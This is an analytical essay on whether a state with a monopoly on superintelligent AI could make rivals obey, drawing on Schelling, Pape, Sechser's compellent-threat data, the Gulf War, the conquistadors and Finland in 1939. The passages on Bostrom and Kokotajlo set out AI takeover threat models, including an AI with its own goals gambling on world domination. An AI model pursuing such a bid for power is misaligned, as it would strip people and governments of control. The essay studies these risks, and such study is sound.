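# Would a Monopoly on Decisive AI Compel Rivals to Submit?

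## What does it mean to compel a rival?

Much writing about advanced AI assumes that the first state to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could make every other state obey it. President Donald Trump gave the popular version of this claim at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, when he said, "Whoever wins Superintelligence wins" (Goli Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the possibility more cautiously. A state with a decisive lead could take international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy, in which one does. The paper also cites analysts who doubt that such a lead would let a state disarm a nuclear rival.

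A state may be able to defeat a rival and still fail to make it obey. It may also get its way over many years without threatening anyone. In the 1960s, strategists thinking about nuclear weapons developed most of the terms for distinguishing these kinds of "winning."

### Superintelligence, monopoly and decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014): "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest a gap like the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. The word has recently become ambiguous, because Trump announced in the same UN speech that American government documents would now call all AI "super intelligence", which would include customer-service chatbots. The claim about obedience concerns only the strict sense.

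An AI monopoly is a period in which one state has an AI capability that others cannot match or offset. A rival with much weaker AI might still prevent a monopoly by hiding its missiles well enough to offset the leader's advantage.

An actor has a monopoly on a technology if no one else has it, but it has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, only if it can dominate all rivals combined. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by Govind Pimpale, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design still better machines and leave humans far behind. Bostrom applied the term to an AI project, which might be a company or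 even the AI itself, and writers on geopolitics later applied it to states. He also distinguished having the advantage from using it to set up what he called a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

Pimpale objects to that separation. He argues that a weapon able to kill 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but gives a democracy none, because no democracy would use it. He therefore counts only advantages that the holder has the political will to use.

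A more recent definition, in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. A state with this kind of advantage can compel its rivals by definition, so the dispute becomes whether any AI could confer it. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether rivals would submit, because a state might be able to conquer the world and still find that nobody obeys it beforehand. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. The United States and Russia, for example, can destroy each other's cities, but neither dominates the other.

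### Taking a thing and making someone give it up

Thomas Schelling, an American economist and one of the main theorists of nuclear strategy, distinguished brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or destroys something directly and only has to overcome the enemy's strength. Coercion uses threats to change what the other side chooses to do, so it depends on what that side wants. For it to work, the victim must have something to lose, understand what the coercer wants, and believe that complying will spare him.

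In Schelling's example, a person using force alone can drag a horse to water but cannot lead it there or make it drink. Similarly, a policeman can knock a man out, but to make him walk to the station, he needs a hold that hurts when the man resists and eases when he walks.

In 1990 the United States demanded that Iraq withdraw its army from Kuwait. Saddam Hussein refused, and an American-led coalition then drove the Iraqis out. Although the United States got what it wanted, Todd Sechser's (2011) dataset of such demands between states, *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, records this as a failed threat followed by a military success.

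Brute force accomplishes only what needs no cooperation. A superintelligent state might wreck a rival's data centres, but that would not persuade the rival's engineers to hand over hidden copies of a model, or its government to admit inspectors for the next twenty years. Writers on AI often overlook this difference between brute force and coercion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a leader that stops all other AI programmes "either through threat or actual military engagement", as though the two were interchangeable. Tami Davis Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) identifies the same confusion in a draft of American joint military doctrine, which used one of Schelling's terms for coercion to mean brute force.

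Schelling recognized that strength can make fighting unnecessary. When nobody doubts how a battle would end, the stronger side can skip it and make its demands, as Hitler did with Austria. Violence, mostly held in reserve, made the Danes submit, and Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards. These cases are probably the best support in Schelling's work for the claim about superintelligence, because they show whole countries giving in to a power they could not hope to resist. But Denmark could not seriously harm Germany in return, while the states that matter most in an AI race can seriously harm each other.

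### Why compelling is harder than deterring

Deterrence is a threat to stop a state from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence, Schelling's term, is a threat to make a state act, give something up or undo what it has done. Schelling explains the difference with cars in "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across the road deters, because an oncoming driver must then decide whether to crash. Making a parked car move is harder, because the approaching driver must be going too fast to stop and still leave the other enough time to start the engine and pull away.

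The Western garrison in Berlin deterred by its presence. In Cuba in 1962, American warnings against installing missiles had already failed, so President Kennedy blockaded the island to compel the Soviet Union to remove them. More recently, in the same speech in which he talked about superintelligence, Trump warned that he could annihilate Iran if it did not agree to a peace deal, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump at UN* (2026). This was an attempt to compel because Iran could not meet the demand by doing nothing.

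Schelling gives several reasons why compellence is the more difficult of the two:

- The compeller has to make the first move, and often has to keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. So the pressure must be something he can bear himself. A threat that is too large works badly here. Schelling recalls a film pirate who puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, until the mate points out that a man with a cut throat can't tell him.
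- A compellent threat needs a deadline. Too short a deadline makes compliance impossible, and with too long a one the target need not bother.
- "Stop" is clear, whereas "go back" raises the question of how far.
- Every threat needs an assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will not suffer harm or further squeezing. The deterrer proves his promise each day that he does not shoot. The compeller asks for trust in advance: move back a mile, and I will not then demand a second one.
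- Obedience to a compellent threat is easy to see. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Taiwan. The Soviet Union could hardly pretend that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

Sechser collects further explanations from other scholars. Giving in may encourage other aggressors, public humiliation stirs up the target's pride, and people fight harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

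The belief that compellence is harder than deterrence rests mostly on Schelling's reasoning, which is strong, and only a little on data. Sechser found 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a change from another under threat of military force. The targets complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. That is a useful baseline, but it does not show that compellence is harder, because nobody can compile a matching list of deterrent threats. A deterrent threat that works leaves no trace, and the deterred state can always maintain that it never meant to attack.

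A state with a monopoly on decisive AI might find it easy to deter attacks on itself. But most of the demands people expect it to make are compellent, because its rivals already have AI programmes, arsenals and governments of their own. Schelling noted that even a demand to stop something already under way works more like compellence than deterrence.

### Punishment and denial

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of bombing campaigns, the political scientist Robert Pape distinguished punishment, the threat to inflict pain, from denial, the threat to make resistance fail. An air force that burns a city so that its people will beg for peace is using punishment. One that destroys the railways supplying the front, so that the generals see they cannot hold it, is using denial. Denial can work without hurting the opponent, as when a chess player resigns after seeing that checkmate is forced.

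Pape set out the target's choice in a formula:

R = B · p(B) − C · p(C)

Here R is the value of resisting, B is what the target would keep by resisting successfully, p(B) is its chance of succeeding, C is the cost that resistance may bring and p(C) is the chance of suffering that cost. The target gives in when R falls below zero. Punishment raises C or p(C), and denial lowers p(B). Pape concluded that conventional bombing seldom coerces by punishment and does better by denial. (He uses "coercion" for what Schelling called compellence, a difference in usage that Sechser warns about.)

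Superintelligence might help a leader make either kind of threat. The leader could threaten to shut down a rival's power grid, or try to show the rival that its missiles would never reach their targets.

### Second strike and disarming strike

For most of history, an army had to beat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the people behind it. Schelling observed that nuclear weapons ended this requirement. A state with them can devastate a country without first defeating its forces, even while losing the war.

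A disarming strike is an attack meant to disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after such an attack. States protect this ability by putting some of their missiles on submarines or mobile trucks, which are hard to find. If both sides have a second strike, neither can gain by shooting first, a condition known as mutually assured destruction. Pimpale concludes that a decisive AI advantage over a nuclear power must disable its weapons, keep its leaders from ordering retaliation, or shield the attacker from the effects of retaliation. Otherwise the weaker state can still answer a demand by threatening to retaliate.

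### A ladder of demands

Finally, submission comes in degrees. What a state can achieve by threatening a rival depends on what it demands, and the demands people imagine a state with superintelligent AI making differ greatly in what they would leave the rival.

| Demand | What the target has left if it obeys |
|---|---|
| A limited concession, such as leaving a disputed valley | Its army, its government and the means to refuse the next demand |
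| Halting its AI programme | The same for now, with a widening gap between it and the leader |
| Giving up its nuclear weapons | Its government, but no way to retaliate |
| Accepting foreign control | Whatever the foreign power allows |

Threats on the bottom rung sometimes work. In June 1945 French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left, and they did, giving up only that valley. The Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba belongs on the same rung. Schelling thought it an unusually favourable case, because the Americans knew exactly what they wanted, the Soviets could do it quickly, and outsiders could more or less check that it was done.

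An order to halt an AI programme has few of those features. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is not easy to count. The rival would also have to comply for years, and Schelling argued that a demand for continuing compliance needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that the coercer can repeat. The next larger demand would make the rival give up what it would need to resist a further one, so it would have to trust the leader's assurance completely. Under the largest demand, the people who decide may have nothing to save by yielding. Schelling called Hitler uncoercible for this reason, though he thought some of Hitler's generals could be coerced.

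Pape's formula shows why success with small demands proves little about larger ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley is worth 10 to a government, that it has a 10% chance of keeping the valley by resisting, and that resistance carries a 50% risk of damage worth 50. Resisting is then worth 1 − 25, or −24, and the government gives way. If the same threat, with the same odds, accompanies a demand for the country's independence, which the government values at 1,000, resisting is worth 100 − 25, or +75, and it holds out. The historical record is also weighted towards smaller demands. Of Sechser's 210 episodes, 123 involved territory and 99 involved policy, while only 23 involved a change of leaders. Major powers were the targets of other major powers in only 20 of 242 pairings.

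The order of the rungs can also vary. A government that believed Trump's slogan would value its AI programme more than its missiles and defend it accordingly.

Failure to compel a small concession is somewhat better evidence about larger demands, since a state that will not give up a valley is unlikely to give up its independence to the same threat. But this inference can be wrong. The state may refuse to give up the valley because it thinks a threat of devastation over so little is a bluff, and it might believe the same threat if the prize were large enough to be worth a war.

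## Why do some people expect the first superintelligent state to dictate terms?

People who expect the first superintelligent state to dictate terms usually base this on how far ahead of its rivals it would be. Schelling thought compellence was hard for reasons such as the need for a deadline and a believable assurance, but those reasons apply to a target that still has some choice about holding out. Proponents argue that if the lead were large enough, a rival would have no means of holding out. They have written a great deal about how such a lead could arise, but much less about how the rival would respond to it.

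### How a small lead could become a large one

Bostrom gave the argument its fullest early statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). Building on I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines, he argued that the project that set off such an "intelligence explosion" could outpace all others and gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. That makes it hard to say how large a lead would be decisive, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sets out research questions for AI policy, still treats that question as open.

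Katja Grace estimates in her guide to the book that a single project with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. A state starts from a much stronger position. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so if it tripled its output while everyone else stood still, it would match the rest of the world combined. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI and robots could plausibly push growth into the tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, output would triple in a little over four years.

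Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) about a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help to design the next. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes the same feedback loop in terms of computer chips. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which in turn get more out of every chip. In May 2026, Anthropic judged American models to be at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought that tighter export controls, combined with a crackdown on Chinese laboratories copying from American models, might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

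How fast the loop runs matters a great deal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented under Grace's guide in 2014 that very fast change could well produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. He saw little reason to think AI exceptional without rapid change. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, similarly argues that if AI spreads through economies as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state need not gain a decisive military advantage.

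### From better AI to better weapons

Aschenbrenner gave the best-known account of how a lead in AI would become military power. A state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and he expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. In his example, if the twentieth century had happened at that speed, armies would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons soon after that.

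If a century of technological progress happens in ten years, a lead of two or three years amounts to twenty or thirty years at the old pace. Aschenbrenner estimates that the United States had about that much of a lead over Iraq in 1991. He therefore argues that "no godlike advances are necessary", since a lead of that size has already won a war. The leader would still have to get its new weapons out of the laboratory and build them in quantity, but he thinks robot factories would take care of that.

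Amodei writes that if one country's military had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of copies of an AI more capable than any Nobel laureate, and other countries had nothing like it, the contest would resemble "a war between humans and mice". His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) suggests that a nation with powerful AI facing one without it, or merely three years behind, might be like Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. The difference between the comparisons matters for dictating terms, because swordsmen could understand an order to lay down their swords and might well obey it after the first volley, while mice lose nearly every encounter with people but don't follow orders.

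The arguments so far leave out nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, accounts for them by distinguishing two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries with, say, a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but nuclear powers could still retaliate. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also upset the nuclear balance, for example by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missiles fired in retaliation.

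A state could be the only one with superintelligence and still lack a strategic monopoly if a rival could retaliate with a few dozen nuclear missiles on submarines. Pimpale's essay and *The Manhattan Trap* both make decisive advantage over a nuclear power depend on undermining its ability to retaliate. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a higher bar, requiring "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would likely overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, while Amodei says only that he is "not totally sure" the deterrent would hold. Whether AI could disable nuclear forces is a large, separate question.

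### Defeating, setting rules, being obeyed

Writers who agree about the weapons imagine quite different outcomes if the leader does get this far.

Aschenbrenner's military passages mostly describe defeating a rival, whose military power the leader could "obliterate" "without taking significant casualties". But in one passage he imagines drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, official and family member with instant death. He also warns that a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries. For the United States, however, he proposes a bargain. Once it is clear that America will win, he thinks it should guarantee China and other adversaries that it will not interfere in their affairs, and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of the technology and rules on safety. He argues that they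 will have to negotiate because "they'll know they won't win".

Aschenbrenner's demand is moderate, since the rival would have to give up the race but its government would be left alone. The guarantee of non-interference provides the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs. But Aschenbrenner does not explain why China would believe a guarantee from a state that could break it at any time. He cites the precedent of nuclear weapons, where the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the 1968 treaty left the Soviet and Chinese arsenals in place and was meant to keep countries without bombs from acquiring them, which is much easier than persuading a country to give up something it already has.

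Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to saying that rivals would obey. They write that the holder of a strategic monopoly could reshape world affairs on its own terms, with "the fate of rivals subject to its will". They do not describe what the holder would demand, what it would threaten or how rivals would respond, partly because they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at a monopoly before it succeeds.

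Amodei fears a global totalitarian dictatorship, which an autocracy could reach by conquest or perhaps, he suggests in the first essay, through surveillance and propaganda alone. If it used only surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense, and there would be no ultimatum to refuse. He hopes for a coalition of democracies strong enough to "contain" autocracies. In the second essay, he wants to draw other countries in by making membership steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so, with each member keeping full authority over its own affairs. He would like the whole world to join eventually but allows that some regimes may not.

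Anthropic makes the most modest claim, though its paper expects a "commanding" American lead if the right policies pass. The lead would let democracies set the "rules and norms" for AI, deter aggression, and give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade, but Beijing would still bargain. The paper also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Even in its optimistic scenario for 2028, China matches each new American capability a year or two later.

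In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori and colleagues call such views the "dominance doctrine", but they note that some proponents hope to press rivals diplomatically without a disabling strike, so "win" can mean either. On its own, Aschenbrenner's forecast of military superiority is only a reason to expect a very lopsided war, and perhaps a good negotiating position for the leading state.

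Bostrom's version ends in control, since a singleton, as he defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. But part of his case for expecting anyone to go that far does not apply to states. *Superintelligent takeover*, an article in *Dialogue Review*, reports his view that many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not stop an artificial system. One is that people are wary of staking everything on a coin toss for double the amount. A commenter under Grace's guide applied this to the United States after 1945, which would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and its own destruction. An AI pursuing its own goals might take that bet. But a human government still decides whether to gamble in a state that owns an obedient superintelligence, so Bostrom's reasoning gives less cause to expect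 a bid for world domination from a state than from a machine.

### The links in the chain

Laid end to end, the argument that an AI monopoly would let a state dictate terms needs all of the following to hold:

1. One state gets a lead in AI that others cannot quickly close.
2. It turns that lead into weapons, or into wealth that buys weapons, while the lead still exists.
3. Its rivals cannot retaliate in a way that it would find unbearable.
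4. The rivals' leaders know this.
5. They give in, when they might have fought, stalled or cheated.
6. The result lasts.

The literature covers this list very unevenly. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic argue at length for the growing lead, and Aschenbrenner also does so for the weapons. On retaliation, the literature offers some concrete suggestions about submarines and missile defence. *Situational Awareness* has only about a sentence in total on whether the rival would understand its position and whether it would then submit. Amadori and colleagues, who set out the dominance doctrine in order to examine it, divide it into an insurmountable lead in AI, the conversion of that lead into a decisive advantage, and the use of that advantage to neutralise opponents. They do not include the rival's decision as a step.

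Some evidence against lasting results comes from the argument's own supporters. Aschenbrenner predicts that new weapons and defences would "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria". If so, they might also upset the leader's position, unless its lead keeps growing. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won the race might be unable to keep its own politics stable.

Someone can be fairly confident in each of the six links and much less confident in the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held. The chance that all six hold is then about 26% (0.8⁶). If each link has a 90% chance, it is about 53%.

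Multiplying probabilities this way can mislead, because anyone can make a plan look unlikely by splitting it into more links. The result is valid only if the probability of each link assumes that the earlier links held, and here that assumption raises several of the probabilities. A gap wide enough to rule out retaliation would also be easier for the rival to see, and a rival that saw it would be more likely to yield. The leader can also skip some links by using brute force, which does not require the rival to know that it is beaten or to agree to anything. That leaves four links, and at 80% each the chance of success is about 41%. But brute force gets the leader only what needs no cooperation.

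The argument therefore depends on how often the side that would lose admits it in advance. Supporters have offered two historical comparisons, and both contain some evidence on this.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how much a lead of twenty or thirty years in military technology matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition at best matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, although attackers normally want to outnumber a prepared defence by three or five to one. The coalition nevertheless destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked in the dark and through dust storms.

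The Gulf War is some of the best historical evidence that a moderate lead in technology can decide a battle. But Aschenbrenner's account begins with the fighting, and the months before it bear more directly on whether a rival submits. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council gave it until 15 January 1991 to leave. Saddam Hussein let the deadline pass even though a huge coalition army had assembled across the border. The coalition then bombed Iraq and its troops for more than five weeks. In mid-February Iraq offered to withdraw, on conditions that the coalition rejected. On 22 February President George H. W. Bush told Iraq to begin an unconditional withdrawal by noon the next day. Iraq did not comply, and the ground war began on the 24th.

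Iraq faced the kind of superiority that Aschenbrenner has in mind, and it still had to be driven out. Part of the reason may be that, by his own figures, the two armies looked about equal on paper, so an Iraqi general counting tanks in January had no obvious cause to despair. The technology's value became clear only in battle, when it was too late to submit. A superintelligent state might have the same trouble if its advantage lay in software and in weapons nobody had yet seen used.

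The bombing somewhat supports the argument. Four weeks of it moved Saddam from refusing outright to offering a conditional withdrawal, so a leading state that showed its power in stages might get more by threats than the coalition did before the bombing began in January. But the rival's offer might still fall short of the demand, as Saddam's did.

Victory did not make Iraq obedient either. The ceasefire required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its nuclear programme under international inspection. Iraq accepted and then obstructed the inspectors for years, although American investigators concluded after 2003 that it had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Saddam stayed in power until the Americans invaded and removed him. Iraq resisted even though it had no nuclear weapons and, apart from firing missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, little means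 of hurting its enemies on their own territory.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The other comparison is older and more dramatic. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm the others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The analogy goes back at least to a comment under Grace's guide in 2014, and Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, worked it out properly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who says plainly that he is no historian, wanted to know whether an AI with few resources could take over the world without godlike technology. His three cases were these:

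- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Its capital fell to him in 1521.
- Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire, which was larger still, in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor, took him hostage and gave orders through him.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 against states that sometimes had more cannons than he did.

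Kokotajlo thinks technology explains part of these conquests' success. More tentatively, he attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests and their victims had never encountered. After commenters objected that he had underrated disease, he added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three long histories.

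In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman, a Cambridge scholar of international relations, argues that Europeans had no general military advantage over other civilisations in this period. According to the London Review Bookshop's summary of the book, he argues instead that Europeans deferred to strong Asian and African states, owed much of their success in the Americas to disease, and ruled the sea largely because the land powers cared little about it. StrategyPage's review, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, adds that Europeans created notable land empires only in the Americas. Elsewhere they mostly held small footholds on the coast. Their trading rights in Asia and Africa depended largely on the goodwill of powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires, according to *Times Higher Education*'s review. The *New York Journal of Books* review describes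 small bands and private companies that relied on local allies and had to get along with their hosts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since neither writer thinks the conquistadors had overwhelming weapons. Kokotajlo takes this as a warning, since a modest edge was enough, while Sharman concludes that the edge was not what mattered. Sharman's explanation fits Cortés and Pizarro well, because smallpox swept Mexico between Cortés's first entry into the capital and his final assault, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Afonso is the better case for Kokotajlo, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Afonso wanted strategic ports and never tried to rule the empires behind them. His success is an example of the smaller kind of demand, which leaves the target with its army and government.

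The line about conquistadors and Aztecs is misleading as a picture of overwhelming force. If the comparison were accurate, superintelligence would be less frightening than Hendrycks and colleagues intend. In his later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards came close to being wiped out several times, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

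In Mexico, Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him for a while. Then the city rose, the Spaniards killed the emperor, and they fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Cortés came back with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. In the talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Cortés convinced the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects, but he had to defeat the Aztecs themselves.

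How the conquered societies were already governed also mattered. Alistair Hennessy, of the University of Warwick, notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly to the Spaniards and their allies, while nomadic and forest peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk point out that the Spanish at first worked through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so for many people only the emperor changed. On this evidence, a modern state run by one party or one man might look like an easier target. But the leading state would need to gain control of that party or ruler, who, unlike Moctezuma or Atahualpa, may be able to strike the attacker's homeland.

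A superintelligent state could copy the Spanish method without the violence by winning over its rival's allies and trading partners, or factions inside the rival's government. This would be much more like politics than an ultimatum, and it would depend on promises. The precedent may make those promises harder to believe. Kokotajlo writes that after the conquest, the Spanish broke their treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region. The Tlaxcalans, who had helped most, kept a favoured status, but as subjects of Spain.

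## Why do weak states defy much stronger ones?

Other weak states have defied much stronger ones, as Iraq did when it refused to leave Kuwait. Finland turned down Stalin's demands in 1939, when the Soviet Union had more than forty times Finland's population. The Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević ignored American demands to withdraw his troops from Kosovo in 1999, and NATO bombed Serbia. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons despite decades of American pressure. These cases have long puzzled political scientists, because a government that is going to lose would seem to do better by giving in at the start.

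Some of these governments probably misjudged the odds. But a weak state can judge the odds correctly and still refuse because it doubts that giving in would make it safe. It may fear ending up like the Tlaxcalans, who helped Spain defeat the Aztecs and became Spanish subjects anyway.

### A model of the choice

A small model makes this reasoning easier to follow. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

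Suppose a strong state demands something that a weaker state values at V. If the weaker state complies, it loses V, and there is a chance q that the strong state still does it further harm H, such as a second demand, an invasion or a coup. If the weaker state refuses, there is a chance f that the strong state takes the thing by force and a chance p that it inflicts damage D.

Cost of complying = V + qH

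Cost of defying = fV + pD

The weaker state complies when it expects to lose less by complying than by defying. All the probabilities are its leaders' estimates, which may be far from the truth. Suppose V is 40, and D and H are both 100.

| What the weaker state expects | f | p | q | Cost of complying | Cost of defying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believable threat and a believable promise | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 40 | 60 | Complies |
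| The same threat with a doubtful promise | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80 | 60 | Defies |
| Overwhelming power with a worthless promise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 130 | 126 | Defies |

In the bottom row, the strong state will almost certainly get what it wants and do great damage in the process. The weaker state defies it anyway because it expects the same damage after complying. Greater power raises f and p, which makes defiance more harmful to the weaker state. But it can also raise q, since a state that can win a war with few losses this year can probably do so next year too.

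Pape's formula for the value of resisting omits q. If q is zero, the weaker state complies when V(1 − f) is less than pD, which is Pape's condition in different notation. His formula therefore applies to a target that fully trusts the coercer's assurance.

In the model, overwhelming power also makes it easier to get the weaker state to comply. With these values of V, D and H, the weaker state complies when p − q is larger than 0.4 × (1 − f). If the strong state has no chance of simply taking the thing, p has to exceed q by more than 40 percentage points. If it has a 90% chance, a gap of just over 4 points is enough, so its promises need to be only slightly credible. If q in the bottom row fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss from complying would be 120 and the weaker state would give in.

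However, H probably depends on what the strong state demands. A country that has given up its nuclear weapons is easier to hurt than one that still has them. If H were 150, q would have to fall below about 0.57 before the weaker state gave in. For a dictator who expects to die after surrendering, H may be larger than any damage his country would suffer in a war.

### Does power make threats work better?

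Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, the source of the 41.4% success rate for compellent threats, allows a rough check on whether power helps. Sechser defines these threats strictly, leaving out threats between countries already at war, threats against rebel groups, hints without a stated demand, and demands that a state accept the loss of land the challenger has already seized. He also leaves out Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the Americans not to cross into North Korea, because they had not yet crossed. He includes bluffs, and ultimatums the challenger hoped would be refused, because the target could not be sure of the challenger's motives at the time.

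Targets complied in full this often:

| Kind of threat | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spends more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spends less | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger mobilises troops or holds conspicuous manoeuvres | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger makes no such show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger is a democracy | 26 of 65 | 40.0% |
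| Challenger is not a democracy | 61 of 145 | 42.1% |

Threats accompanied by shows of force were more likely to succeed, which suggests that targets respond when they find a threat more believable. But militarily superior challengers failed more often, and nuclear-armed challengers facing non-nuclear targets did even worse.

This doesn't mean that buying more weapons makes a state's threats fail. A weak country seldom threatens a stronger one unless it cares a great deal about the issue and has some reason to expect success, whereas a great power can risk careless ultimatums. The table compares success rates without adjusting for how much the challenger demanded. It also omits governments that gave in before anyone threatened them, and the strongest states may get much of what they want that way. The dataset is therefore decent evidence that superiority doesn't reliably produce obedience,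 but weak evidence that it makes threats less effective.

### Refusing one demand to prevent the next

Sechser (2010) proposes in *Goliath's Curse* that reputation explains part of the pattern. A state that gives in once looks likely to give in again, so it stands to lose more than what it concedes. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or add a payment, and even a target concerned about its reputation would accept. But Sechser argues that militarily stronger challengers are more likely to underestimate this further loss and offer too little to make up for it. One plausible reason is that a challenger knows whether it intends to make more demands and may forget that its target doesn't know this.

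Sechser's main example, which he describes at more length in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, is the Soviet Union's pressure on Finland. Stalin expected a German attack sooner or later and wanted a deeper defence around Leningrad. In 1939 he demanded a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, anchorage rights in Finnish ports and several islands. Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw that the Russians were testing how much they would concede and refused to go along, though they did make counteroffers. Stalin softened some of his demands, but he believed that Finland would not dare to fight, and he invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of war, Finland gave up more territory than he had originally asked for, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers were dead.

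Finland suffered the damage of war and still lost about a tenth of its territory, but it stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also faced Soviet demands in the autumn of 1939. All three agreed to let in Soviet garrisons, and the Soviet Union occupied and annexed them in the summer of 1940. The comparison is imperfect, because Finland was harder to invade and its resistance won it sympathy abroad. Its leaders also couldn't have known in November what would happen to the Baltic states the following June. Still, the Baltic case is about the best evidence that a weak state's fear of the next demand can be correct.

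Later work gives the reputation argument some support beyond a single case. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 threats and found that states give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges. Targets resisted more often if the challenger was close by, had attacked them before or could send its forces a long way. But those factors might also affect how believable the threat is, and Sechser concedes that his data cannot prove that fear of future demands causes the resistance.

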